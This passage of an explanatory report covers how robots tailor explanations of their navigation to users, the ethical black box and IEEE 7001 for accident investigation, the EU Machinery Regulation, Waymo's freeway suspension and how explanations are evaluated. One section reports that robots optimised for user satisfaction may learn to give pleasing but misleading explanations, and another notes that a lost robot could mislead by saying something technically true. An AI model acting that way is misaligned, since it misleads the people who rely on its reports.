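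The picture could be a reasonable choice even if the visitor is more likely to prefer text. Suppose a preferred form earns 1 point, and the time spent reading text subtracts 0.3 points, while looking at a picture subtracts nothing. If the probability that the visitor prefers text is 0.6, text would be worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points on average, and a picture 0.4. These numbers are invented, and Halilovic and colleagues give no reward values that would show whether something similar happened in their example.

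The code has clearer faults, such as drawing "wants text" and "wants a picture" independently at random, although the two are meant to be alternatives.

| | Wants a picture | Doesn't want a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Wants text | 24% | 36% |
| Doesn't want text | 16% | 24% |

The visitor wants both text and a picture 24 per cent of the time, and neither 24 per cent of the time. The other three preferences have the same fault, so the draws produce exactly one option for all four preferences only 17 per cent of the time. (This figure assumes a correction to a line that assigns the local-scope probability to the global variable, which is probably a typing error.) Drawing once for each preference would fix the fault, because a visitor who wants text would then not want a picture, and vice versa.

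The model's treatment of what the robot knows would be harder to fix. The visitor's current preference is part of the state, and a planner of this kind normally has access to the state. A real robot can't see a visitor's preference and has to infer it from what she says or does. The model also draws her preferences again at every step, so she might want text while the robot is fetching the book and a picture when it arrives. Halilovic and colleagues intend this to represent changing preferences, but 0.6 could also mean that six visitors in ten always want text. In that case, the robot could ask each visitor once and remember the answer.

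Halilovic and colleagues set the probabilities by hand and did not test the model on users. They write that the model accounts for whether a user is calm, confused or stressed, but the code in their paper includes none of these states. They acknowledge that the probabilities may need adjusting with real data, which could take a lot of time. The paper therefore offers a way to state the problem, but no evidence yet that the model would benefit visitors.

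A 2024 user study provides some evidence about one of the four preferences. Halilovic and two colleagues asked people whether they preferred pictures, text or both, and in most situations people preferred both. Halilovic (2025), who summarises the study in *Explainable Robot Navigation*, attributes this to the combination giving them the most information. The library model doesn't offer the combination, although its faulty draws sometimes produce a visitor who wants it.

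### Learning a person's preferences

Halilovic and colleagues suggest that later versions should learn from users' feedback. A simple way to do this is with a Beta distribution, which describes the robot's uncertainty about a probability using two numbers that work like counts. A robot that starts with Beta(2,2) behaves as if it had already seen the visitor ask for text twice and for a picture twice. If she then asks for text in five of six encounters, the counts become 7 and 3:

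estimated probability of preferring text = (2 + 5) / (2 + 2 + 6) = 0.7

The raw proportion, five out of six, is 0.83. The starting counts pull the estimate towards a half, which prevents the robot from drawing strong conclusions from a few encounters. The robot should still be cautious, because 95 per cent of the new distribution lies between 0.40 and 0.93, and there is a 9 per cent chance that she would choose pictures more often than text.

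*Parametric User Abstractions for Controllable and Adaptive Explanation in Human–Robot Interaction* (Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic, May 2026) proposed a user model that learns in this way. The model represents a person's general preferences, how these change with the situation, and how they depend on one another. For example, someone might want a detailed explanation only if it comes with a picture, or accept an unrequested one only when something is urgent. Representing these dependencies improves on the library example, where multiplying the probabilities can't show whether anyone wants a long explanation with little detail. The example choice of representation is now between text alone and a combination of media, which fits the earlier user study better.

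The new model also separates the content of an explanation from its form. If a chair is blocking the aisle, the robot gives every visitor that reason and varies only the presentation. It scores the explanations that meet its safety, task and social constraints, then picks the one with the highest score.

Learning from a yes or no after each explanation is harder than it looks from the formula. If a visitor rejects a long text, her answer doesn't show whether she disliked the length or the use of text. Halilovic and colleagues have the robot update the "relevant" parts of the user model, but don't specify how it should identify them. A robot that always picks the highest-scoring form may also never learn that a visitor who is content with text would prefer a picture. To find out, it would have to try other forms occasionally or ask the visitor.

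In AIhub's *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (2025), Halilovic said he planned to have robots learn from feedback in real time and to run more user studies. The 2026 paper provides a design for the learning, but it describes the model as conceptual, doesn't test it on people, and leaves evaluation to future work.

Many users, such as library visitors who come only once, will also give too little feedback to learn from. *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability* (Doğan, Markelius and Gunes, 2026) recommends adapting to groups of similar users first and to individuals as more data become available. If six of ten earlier visitors preferred text, the robot could start with a Beta(6,4) prior. It would then estimate the probability of preferring text as 0.6 for a newcomer, instead of 0.5, and as 0.69 for the visitor who asked for text five times out of six.

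### Telling people how they can help

Users also differ in whether they can do anything about the robot's problem. Someone standing next to a chair that is blocking the robot could move the chair, so a request may be more useful to them than a description of the robot's route. In *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026) have the robot work out what to request using the "affordances" of nearby objects, meaning what someone can do with them. For example, a chair can be moved, a door can be opened and a person can step aside.

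The method works in three steps:

1. The robot calculates the cost of its best route. If there is no route, the cost is infinite.
2. It imagines one change at a time, such as an open cabinet or a moved chair, and recalculates the cost.
3. It ranks the changes by how much they reduce the cost, with a large bonus for any change that makes an impossible trip possible.

In their example, a chair and a cabinet stand in front of the robot, but only opening the cabinet would clear a route. The robot therefore asks, "Please open the cabinet in front of me", and adds that this will let it reach the bookshelf. With a simpler method that picked the nearest object, the robot might have asked someone to move the chair, which wouldn't have helped.

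Halilovic and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated libraries, 189 of which contained at least one object that was relevant by their definition. In those libraries, 78 per cent of the robot's top two suggestions were relevant, compared with 61 per cent for a method that ranked objects by their position relative to the direct route. With eight extra objects in each library, the figures were 88 and 57 per cent. The advantage isn't surprising, because they counted a change as relevant if it improved the direct route, and their method calculates almost the same thing. They haven't yet tried the method on a real robot or asked anyone to act on its requests.

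Because the robot considers one change at a time, it also has nothing to ask for when a chair and a trolley both block the only route. Moving either one alone leaves the robot stuck, so both score zero. The bed and linen trolley in the hospital corridor caused the same problem for removal tests. The robot also doesn't consider who is listening. A nurse can push a bed out of the way, but a patient on crutches can't, so it would be better to ask the patient to call someone.

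### Adapting explanations with language models

Language models can rewrite an explanation in almost any length or tone, which gives a robot far more options than the library model's 16. The simplest approach is to let the user choose. With the software described in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, a user who finds an explanation too long can reply "Make the explanation shorter". The robot doesn't need a profile of the user for this, but the user has to go through the long version first.

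Gebellí and colleagues' software adjusts the length of its explanations to each user without the user having to ask. It records what it has explained to each user and estimates the probability that they still remember each item as P = e^(−λt), where t is the time since the explanation and λ is the rate of forgetting. If λ were 0.05 per day, for example, the probability would be 70 per cent after a week and 22 per cent after a month. The software requests a shorter explanation from the language model when the user probably remembers more.

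In simulated conversations, the version with the best balance shortened explanations of familiar topics by 39 per cent after a week and 26 per cent after a month, but shortened explanations of new topics by only 3 to 4 per cent. Choosing which memories to use was essential, because a simpler version that gave the language model everything the user had heard shortened explanations by about 65 per cent after a week, whether the topic was familiar or not.

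But the user may not have understood the explanations recorded in the list. On the geriatric ward, staff became more confident but less accurate about some points. If the robot assumes that such users already know how it works, it may leave out the details that would correct their mistakes.

*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that explains plans for teams of robots and people and adapts its explanations to groups of users. It chooses the level of detail, tone and format separately for AI experts, for specialists in fields such as finance, and for non-experts. It learns from how many explanations each group accepts and rejects, using the same calculation as above but starting with Beta(1,1). In a demonstration, the AI experts' counts for explanations in paragraphs rose from 29 acceptances and 8 rejections to 34 acceptances and 57 rejections.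 The estimated acceptance rate fell from 77 to 38 per cent, and COMPASS switched to a step-by-step list.

COMPASS also treats a user's attention and understanding as hidden states, which it has to estimate from imperfect evidence. This is more realistic than the library model, which treats the user's preferences as known. However, Vázquez and colleagues assume another program will estimate attention and understanding, and don't build one.

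They also asked 32 people to rate the detail, tone and format of an explanation, choose what they would prefer, and rate a new version based on their choices. For a construction plan, 40 of the 96 ratings went up, 30 went down and 26 stayed the same. For a farming plan, 45 went up, 23 went down and 28 stayed the same. Following people's preferences raised ratings more often than it lowered them, but fewer than half of the ratings went up for either plan.

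People may mean different things by words such as "detailed". Of the 19 participants whose first explanation of the construction plan was written to be highly detailed, 12 described it as a summary. Users could also interpret "rich" and "poor" explanations differently, so a robot that offers both would do better to show an example of each before asking which they prefer.

### When the preferred form isn't the best one

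The most serious objection to matching explanations to users' preferences is that people may prefer one form but understand another better. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) tested this in a driving simulator in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants directed a self-driving car through a city with advice from a digital assistant, which explained its advice with a sentence, a picture with important areas highlighted, or a decision tree. About 30 per cent of the advice was wrong, and the researchers had taught participants to spot signs of wrong advice in the explanations, such as an irrelevant mention of the weather.

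In the first study, with 30 people, sentences were the most popular form and decision trees the least. Participants also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted pictures. But people didn't do best with the form they favoured. Decision trees took the longest to read, yet they led to the fewest mistakes in a row, perhaps because they helped people see where they had gone wrong.

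In the second study, 60 people each tried two ways of choosing the form. One strategy chose according to what the participant said they liked. Another balanced this against how well they had done with each form:

chance of choosing a form = λ × (chance based on preference) + (1 − λ) × (chance based on performance)

The assistant predicted which way the participant would turn and set λ to the probability that they would take the best route. When λ was 0.8, the participant's preference counted most, and when it was 0.2, their past performance did.

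Participants gave more positive feedback during the drive when the assistant followed their preferences, but they also accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes than with the balanced strategy. A robot that learns only from whether people like its explanations could therefore learn to give pleasing but misleading ones. The rewards in the library model and the counts in COMPASS carry the same risk. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) likewise criticises researchers' reliance on satisfaction surveys and examines whether such surveys can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones.

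Silva and colleagues' results don't strongly support personalisation. The balanced strategy was no better than giving everyone sentences, so it would mainly be useful when designers don't know which form works best. To calculate λ, the assistant also had to know the best turn. A real assistant with that knowledge could simply recommend that turn, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such information may be hard to get outside a simulator. In addition, most participants were university students.

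A robot can still learn from how well its users decide when the right decision becomes clear later. The delivery robot could check whether a nurse who read its message waited for the medicines or fetched them herself, and whether that was the better choice. The robot would learn more slowly this way than from a thumbs-up, but what it learned would be more useful.

Doğan and colleagues add that tailoring an explanation to a user can make a robot seem more capable than it is. They recommend that robots explain only what they can reliably justify and make their uncertainty clear. If a nurse prefers short messages, for instance, the robot can leave out the details of its route, but it should keep the word "probably" in its arrival time.

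### Privacy and shared spaces

To adapt its explanations to individuals, a robot has to recognise them and store information about them. Gebellí and colleagues assume that a separate, privacy-aware system will recognise them. This assumption is reasonable on a ward where staff receive explanations on their phones, but harder to justify in a library, where recognising a visitor might require storing facial data just to learn whether she prefers explanations with pictures.

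The robot may also draw the wrong conclusions from what it observes. Doğan and colleagues warn that language models trained mostly on the behaviour of neurotypical people may misinterpret an autistic person's gaze or tone of voice. In their example, a robot explains, "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable". This explanation could be faithful to the robot's behaviour and still be wrong about the person. But it gives them a chance to object, which they would not have if the robot silently kept its distance.

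Some of these problems disappear if people can state their preferences. A library could store a visitor's choice with her library card, and she could change or delete it. This would be especially important for disabled visitors. A blind visitor needs speech from the start, and shouldn't have to reject several pictures before the robot switches to speech.

Robots in shared spaces must also handle several people at once. In *HARMONI*, Malécot, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) developed software for this and tried it with patients and experts. In one of their nursing-home scenarios, the robot reminds one resident about an appointment, and another resident interrupts to ask about her own. When the second resident then asks, "Where is the appointment?", the robot has to link the question to her appointment rather than the first resident's. HARMONI identifies the speaker from lip movements, retrieves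 their profile using face recognition, and estimates their age, gender and emotion.

To keep people's profiles apart, the robot must collect more information about them. HARMONI filters sensitive details out of its replies and displays the updated profile on a screen so that users can see what it has stored. The display makes the system more transparent to the person profiled, but other residents in a shared room might read it too.

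When several people need the answer, knowing who asked the question is not enough to choose its form. Suppose one visitor prefers text to a picture with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2. Text has the higher average, 0.55 against 0.45 for a picture, but it will probably disappoint the second visitor. Text with a picture might suit both, and it was the most popular choice in most situations in Halilovic's study.

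In a hospital corridor, the delivery robot could use the same short message, spoken and shown on its screen, to tell everyone that it is turning back because the way is blocked. It could then send the new arrival time to the phone of the nurse who ordered the medicines, in the form she has chosen. The robot wouldn't need to recognise anyone in the corridor, and passers-by wouldn't learn which patient the medicines were for.

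## Records, standards and law for holding someone to account

Suppose the delivery robot tells a nurse that it is turning back because a bed is in the way. The medicines reach the ward two hours late, and the patient gets worse. The message may have helped the nurse at the time, but when the hospital's incident panel meets a month later, it needs a record of what the robot sensed and decided, as well as her memory of the message. Engineers can build that record into the robot. The panel also needs a person or organisation that has to answer its questions, which only contracts and laws can require, and the authority to act on the answers.

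### The ethical black box

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry an "ethical black box", a version of an aircraft's flight recorder. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* describes their proposal that the law should require one in every robot. Despite its name, the box makes no ethical decisions. According to Kunze, Gunes and colleagues in *Towards Explainable and Trustworthy Collaborative Robots through Embodied Question Answering*, its supporters think it would be irresponsible to deploy a robot without one.

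Ordinary recorders often don't capture why a machine acted as it did. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, driverless cars had simple event recorders that showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft standard for the box that anyone can use. It has three kinds of record:

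- One record describes the robot. It must include the robot's name, its manufacturer, and the name and contact details of a responsible person.
- One record describes the log, including how many entries it holds and the dates of the oldest and newest.
- The remaining records describe what the robot did. They can include sensor readings, movements, battery level, camera pictures, users' commands, the robot's replies, and its decisions with the reasons for them.

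In the draft's sample entry, a small wheeled robot turns left to avoid something on its right. The entry gives the angles of both wheels, the readings from eight infrared sensors, a code for the decision and the reason "obstacle detected". Two neighbouring sensors read 0.23 and 0.15 while the other six read 0.05, so an investigator can see that the reason fits the readings. But the investigator would need a picture to identify the obstacle.

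The draft makes nearly all of this optional. An entry about the robot's conduct must contain the time and a checksum, which shows whether the data is corrupted, but needn't contain any sensor readings or decisions. A supplier could follow the draft and still have a log that is useless to the incident panel. The compulsory contact details are more helpful because they give the panel someone to call, but the draft doesn't require that person to answer.

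The box also overwrites its oldest entries when it is full. The draft suggests recording movements about every 2 seconds and pictures about every 10. Each picture in its sample log is 307,200 bytes, and the box stores pictures as text, using two characters per byte. A robot running day and night would produce about 5.3 gigabytes of pictures a day, so a 32-gigabyte card would hold six days. By the time the incident panel met, the record of the late delivery would be gone unless someone had copied it. Entries without pictures are much smaller. If each took 300 characters, a year of them would fit into 5 gigabytes, so the hospital could keep the decisions for far longer than the pictures.

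Small recording errors can matter too. In the draft's sample log, a user tells the robot to halt and later tells it to run again, but both commands have the same time stamp. The second stamp must be a mistake, because the entries around it are about 12 seconds later. An investigator who read the entries in order would notice the error, but one who sorted them by time would find two contradictory commands at the same instant.

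Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use the box to answer "why did you just do that?", but acknowledge in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule, because the robot would have to read from its own box. A separate program could avoid most of the problem by reading a copy of the log and answering the user without sending the robot any commands. The nurse and the incident panel would then get their reasons from the same record. Those reasons would still be only as faithful as the software that wrote them, so if a language model had guessed why the robot turned back, the box would contain that guess.

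### Staged accidents

Winfield and Jirotka's project, RoboTIPS, tested the ethical black box by staging accidents with volunteers and asking investigators to find out what had happened. In the pilot, described in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022), a neighbour finds an elderly man injured on his kitchen floor while Pepper, a humanoid robot, wanders about. The robot should have called for help when the man stopped moving, but apparently didn't. Two investigators who hadn't seen the script inspected the scene, read the log and interviewed five people. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, although the witnesses weren't always reliable.

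RoboTIPS (2025) reports that a different pair of investigators also succeeded when the team staged the full version in July 2022. In June 2023, in a scenario involving a software virus, investigators found out why a girl's robotic dog had started to misbehave. The team acted out only the investigation that time, because the harm to the girl was psychological.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the most informative trial, which took place in February 2024. The trial involved a powered frame worn on the arms to help a worker lift. The wearer's muscles control the frame, so it isn't an autonomous robot in the usual sense, but its log raises the same problems. In the simulated accident, a warehouse worker called Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul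 then carries on unsupervised. The frame loses power while he is lifting a box, and the box hits him in the face.

The investigators couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the frame's arms at the time, which suggested that he hadn't. But an unplanned fault had kept the box from recording the signals from Paul's muscles. The box also measured movement only at the elbows, so it might have missed a shove with the shoulder.

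They were much more confident about the second accident, because every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell. Winfield and colleagues call this unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but later in the paper they rightly point out that a fault in the box could also produce zeros. They recommend that the box regularly record a "heartbeat" to show that the robot is switched on and working. The log was convincing here partly because it agreed with Paul, who said the frame had stopped responding, and with the paramedic, who couldn't bend its arm.

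The investigators recommended that the frame not freeze under load when the power fails, and that it sound an alarm if its muscle sensors stop working. They also recommended that the company require workers to wait for a supervisor. A log alone would be unlikely to have led to that last recommendation, since it doesn't show who was supposed to be in the room. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, therefore treat the log as one source of evidence, to consider alongside the accounts of the people who were there.

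The investigators also had trouble reading the log, and asked for software that could plot or replay it. Kunze and colleagues propose using a language model to answer investigators' questions about the log in ordinary language. In their invented example, a robot arm has injured someone, and the investigator asks what the arm was doing on Monday morning. The investigator learns that a person entered the workspace at 10:29 and that the arm detected unusual forces at 10:34. This would be quicker than reading thousands of entries, but Kunze and colleagues acknowledge they can't guarantee the model will reason correctly about the data. An investigator would still have to check anything important against the original entries.

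These trials show that investigators can use such a log, but not how much it helps, because no one investigated the same accident without it. The project team also wrote the scenarios and judged the results, and the lead investigator of the exoskeleton accident had previously written about robot accidents with Winfield. The manufacturer helped stage that accident, and one of the paper's authors played its representative and answered the investigators' questions. After a real accident, the manufacturer might be at fault and might also be the only one able to read the log.

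### IEEE 7001 and its levels

A black box is mainly for investigators. The engineering standard IEEE 7001, published in March 2022, covers investigators and four other groups: users, the general public, the agencies that certify safety, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For each group, it sets levels of transparency from 0 (little or none) to 5.

The table combines the users' and investigators' levels for robots. Most of it comes from Winfield and colleagues' 2021 paper describing the draft.

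| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that sets out how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an existing standard and includes major decisions |
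| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user and the situation | Tools for visualising the log |

The 2021 paper left level 5 for users undefined. The definition above comes from *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024), which used the August 2021 draft of the standard and found no significant differences between its levels for users and those in the published version. *Mind The Gap* also gives slightly broader wording for the other levels. Level 3, for instance, is a way to get a brief and immediate explanation of the system's most recent activity, which needn't be an answer to a spoken question. The definition of transparency now refers to "truthful" information, where the 2021 paper had "honest". The change may be only stylistic, but a truthful statement can still mislead. For example,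 a robot that has lost its way can truthfully announce "I am taking a different route" without revealing that it is lost.

A robot at level 4 for investigators must also meet levels 1 to 3. The levels for users aren't cumulative, so a robot can reach level 3 without having a manual, and level 4 isn't necessarily better than level 3. The nurse whose medicines are late needs to know why the robot turned back, and a robot that can only answer "what would you do if…?" wouldn't help her.

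### A vacuum cleaner for hospitals

Winfield and colleagues show how to use the levels with an invented company, nextVac, which makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell them to hospitals. The company talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, then chooses a level for each group.

| Group | Levels | What the company will provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
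| General public | 1 and 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, and information about its sensors and data |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, descriptions of the system and its testing, and a simulation |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes major decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment and records of how the company carried these out |

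The company leaves out the "why" function because the robot will have only a few behaviours, which its lights and sounds can indicate. It also leaves the reasons for decisions out of the log, on similar grounds and because the robot won't learn.

The problem with this argument is that a robot can have several reasons for the same behaviour, as with the delivery robot's turn in the corridor. Suppose the vacuum cleaner stops in a dark corridor and a patient trips over it. It may have stopped because it detected the patient, or because its brush had jammed an hour earlier. The company would need to change the robot's braking in the first case and make it call for help in the second. The sensor readings might show which it was, but a robot with simple rules could record the reason in a few characters, so its simplicity is a better argument for logging its reasons than for leaving them out.

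The promise to store no personal data also conflicts with level 3 for investigators. Level 3 includes level 1, which requires a recording of the robot's surroundings, and a camera in a hospital corridor would record patients. The company might be able to use a distance scanner instead, which could show that a person was there without identifying them.

nextVac's choices aren't final, however. It will next assess the design for ethical risks using BS 8611, a British guide that, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), lists 20 ethical hazards and risks. It will then revise the design and repeat the process. Winfield and colleagues think that one advantage of the table is that it makes the company justify the levels it leaves out. A hospital that disagreed with the justification could object before anyone built the robot.

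### The standard's limits and adoption

A robot complies with the 2021 draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a good manual and no log would qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that "compliant" is misleading by itself and want suppliers to state the level for every group. Assessors determine a level by checking whether the required feature is present. This is practical, but it is a weak check on a "why" function, because a function that gives plausible but false answers would also pass. Assessors would need something like the removal tests described earlier to detect false answers.

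Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge several problems:

- The standard doesn't tell designers how to achieve a level, and in 2021 some of the higher ones were still research problems.
- The drafting group debated whether a robot should interpret its own records for people, since an interpretation can add errors or bias that a plain log wouldn't have.
- Explanations can make people overconfident in a system.
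- Transparency can conflict with privacy and security. An explanation from a robotic teddy bear, for example, might reveal something personal about the child who owns it.

They hoped that others would develop more specific standards from it, for healthcare or vehicles for instance.

There is little evidence that companies use the standard. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists no use cases for it, though the catalogue relies on people to submit them. Researchers, including the team behind the interaction table on the geriatric ward, have shown some interest.

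Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design automated systems and interviewed 22 of them. Thirty of the 36 who answered the question agreed that transparency for users was important, but only 10 of the 40 said they were likely to provide level 3. Each interviewee considered one of levels 1 to 3 for a specific system. Four thought it appropriate, 11 thought so only under certain conditions, and seven didn't. Several objected that the levels were too vague to build from. One software engineer said he couldn't judge whether information was accessible without knowing who the users were and what they needed to know. User-centred design is meant to find this out.

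The study took place in late 2021, before the standard was published, so it can't show how many designers use it now. The interviews were about systems that moderate videos and score loan applicants. Robot designers might see more use for a "why" function, since their users can watch the machine do something odd. But 18 of the 22 interviewees didn't use any standards when designing what users see, and a voluntary standard probably won't change that unless customers or regulators ask for it.

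### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and will require some robots to explain their plans. Under section 1.1.6(g) of Annex III, certain machines must, where relevant, give operators an understandable account of what the machine will do next and the reason for it. They must also respond to people appropriately, for instance through words, gestures or facial expressions.

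The duty covers only some robots and people. It applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. A delivery robot that learns from experience probably qualifies, but one that follows fixed rules may not, even though its behaviour would be much easier to explain. The regulation also excludes cars and most household appliances, so it would generally cover nextVac's hospital model but not its domestic ones.

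"Operators" are the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A porter who loads the delivery robot is an operator, and a nurse who sends it on an errand may be one too, but a patient who meets it in the corridor isn't. The duty belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, which may be why it doesn't cover bystanders. Manufacturers also have some leeway. Where current technology doesn't allow them to meet the annex's requirements in full, they must come as close as they can.

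Section 1.2.1 requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour be able to record data about the decisions of their software-based safety systems, and that each piece of data be kept for a year. A separate rule requires a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, which must be available for five years after each upload. Both records are "exclusively" for demonstrating that the machine conforms to the annex when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

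The regulation and IEEE 7001 therefore give different people different information.

| Provision | What it covers | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, level 3 for users | What the robot has just done | The user |
| IEEE 7001, level 4 for users | What the robot would do in a given situation | The user |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.6(g) | What the robot is going to do, and why | Operators |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1 | Decisions by safety systems over the past year | A national authority, on request |

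Unlike the IEEE "why" function, which explains what a robot has already done, the regulation's duty to explain covers only what a robot is about to do. If the delivery robot announces "I am going to turn back because a bed is in the way" and then turns, it has complied with section 1.1.6(g). A nurse who arrives a minute later and asks why it left has no right to an answer under that section. These provisions also do not entitle her, the patient or the patient's family to see the record. An injured person may be able to obtain it under other laws, such as those on product liability or data protection, but the data may no longer exist if they start a claim after 13 months.

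The one-year record might not help the incident panel even if the panel could see it. It covers systems that perform a safety function, such as an emergency stop when someone steps in front of the robot. Taking another route because of a bed is ordinary navigation, so the manufacturer may not have to record that decision. The late medicines could still harm a patient, even if the robot's safety system made no relevant decision. Similarly, when the self-driving car's planner ignored a cyclist, such a record would have shown that the safety system stopped the car, but not necessarily that the planner was at fault.

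The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to log events automatically. Any such duties for robots will start later than those in the Machinery Regulation. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. A hospital in the EU therefore can't rely on these duties for a fuller record during most of 2027.

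### Waymo's freeway suspension

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its regulatory power to hold Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to account. On 11 November 2026, it changed Waymo's permit to ban the company's driverless cars from freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active roadworks and that the DMV considered them an "imminent hazard to public safety". In *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Campbell (2026) describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries had resulted.

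In Bovens's terms, Waymo was the actor and the DMV was the forum. California's updated rules require companies to give the DMV data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and mileage, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. They also let the DMV restrict where a company's vehicles may go without withdrawing its permit. The DMV then gave the public an account of its own decision through its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, who told reporters that the order covered both operating and testing on all California freeways, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026).

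None of this depended on a car explaining itself to its passengers. A passenger might have found it useful to hear why the car was entering a construction zone, especially if there was still time to stop it. But the DMV could act on a pattern of incidents without the car's explanation of each one. A video that spread widely online showed the car passing the patrol vehicle, but only Waymo's records could show whether the car had failed to recognise the patrol vehicle or had recognised it and misjudged what that vehicle was doing. Waymo's engineers need to know which happened so they can fix the fault, and the DMV needs to know so it can judge whether they have fixed it.

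The DMV has authority only within California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo stopped them in all five, but the order covered only the two in California. Waymo itself chose to stop in the other three, and it doesn't need the DMV's permission to resume there.

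A hospital can set up a similar arrangement on a small scale when it buys a delivery robot. The contract could require the supplier to log each major decision the robot makes and the reason for it, keep the log for as long as a patient can bring a claim, and name someone who must answer the incident panel's questions. It could also let the panel take the robot off a ward until the supplier fixes a fault. The hospital would still have to decide whether patients and their families may see the log, and it may be reluctant to show them because the log could reveal that the hospital was at fault.

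## Measuring whether an explanation works

A delivery robot's "why" function can meet every clause of the supplier's contract and still leave nurses unsure whether to wait for their medicines or fetch them. The only way to find out whether the explanations work is to test them on people, and the result depends heavily on what the researchers measure. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for AI systems in general, which robot researchers have borrowed. The table shows its main kinds of measure. The sample statements say "robot" where the originals offer a choice of "software, algorithm, tool", and the last task is invented.

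| What researchers measure | Sample statement or task | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, judged by experts | "The explanation of how the robot works is sufficiently complete" (yes or no) | Whether nurses understand it |
| Users' satisfaction | "This explanation of how the robot works has sufficient detail" (1 to 5) | Whether they understand it correctly |
| Users' mental models | Predict what the robot will do next | Whether they make better decisions |
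| Trust | "I am wary of the robot" (1 to 5) | Whether the robot deserves it |
| Joint performance | Time how long the medicines take to reach the patient | Whether the explanation made the difference |

(Hoffman and colleagues also measure curiosity, by having users tick their reasons for requesting an explanation. This is more useful for finding out what people need than for testing what they got.)

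The experts' checklist has seven statements, and researchers who didn't build the system should fill it in. They can do this before any nurse has used the robot, so it is an easy way to find and remove bad wording. Users rate almost the same statements after using the system. But Hoffman and colleagues warn that people can feel satisfied with an explanation even when their understanding is incomplete or wrong. Neither kind of rating replaces removal tests for checking whether an explanation is faithful.

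One of the eight statements on the trust scale includes the words "I can count on it to be correct all the time." A nurse with calibrated trust should disagree, because the robot is sometimes wrong, but disagreeing lowers her score. A team that aimed for the highest possible score would therefore be encouraging too much trust.

### Ratings of a robotic guide dog

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used ratings to compare three versions of a robotic guide dog's explanations. The four-legged robot led 12 people along a hallway by a rigid handle, past chairs and pedestrians, while a language model supplied spoken comments of up to eight words. Two participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person walked two paths with each version, and after every walk rated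 14 statements about trust and seven about the explanations.

| What the comments drew on | Time between comments | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles in one camera frame | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles in one camera frame, and the planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles in four camera frames, and the planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Participants were significantly more satisfied with the middle version than with the more frequent one. They also trusted it more (3.81 versus 3.49), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference in satisfaction between the middle version and the one without the route was also not significant.

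The correction matters because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the versions really made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so even when there is nothing to find, about one comparison in 20 will pass. Three versions make three pairs to compare, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as 14 per cent if the comparisons are independent. For individual statements, Young and colleagues used the Dunn–Šidák correction, where m is the number of comparisons:

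corrected p = 1 − (1 − p)^m

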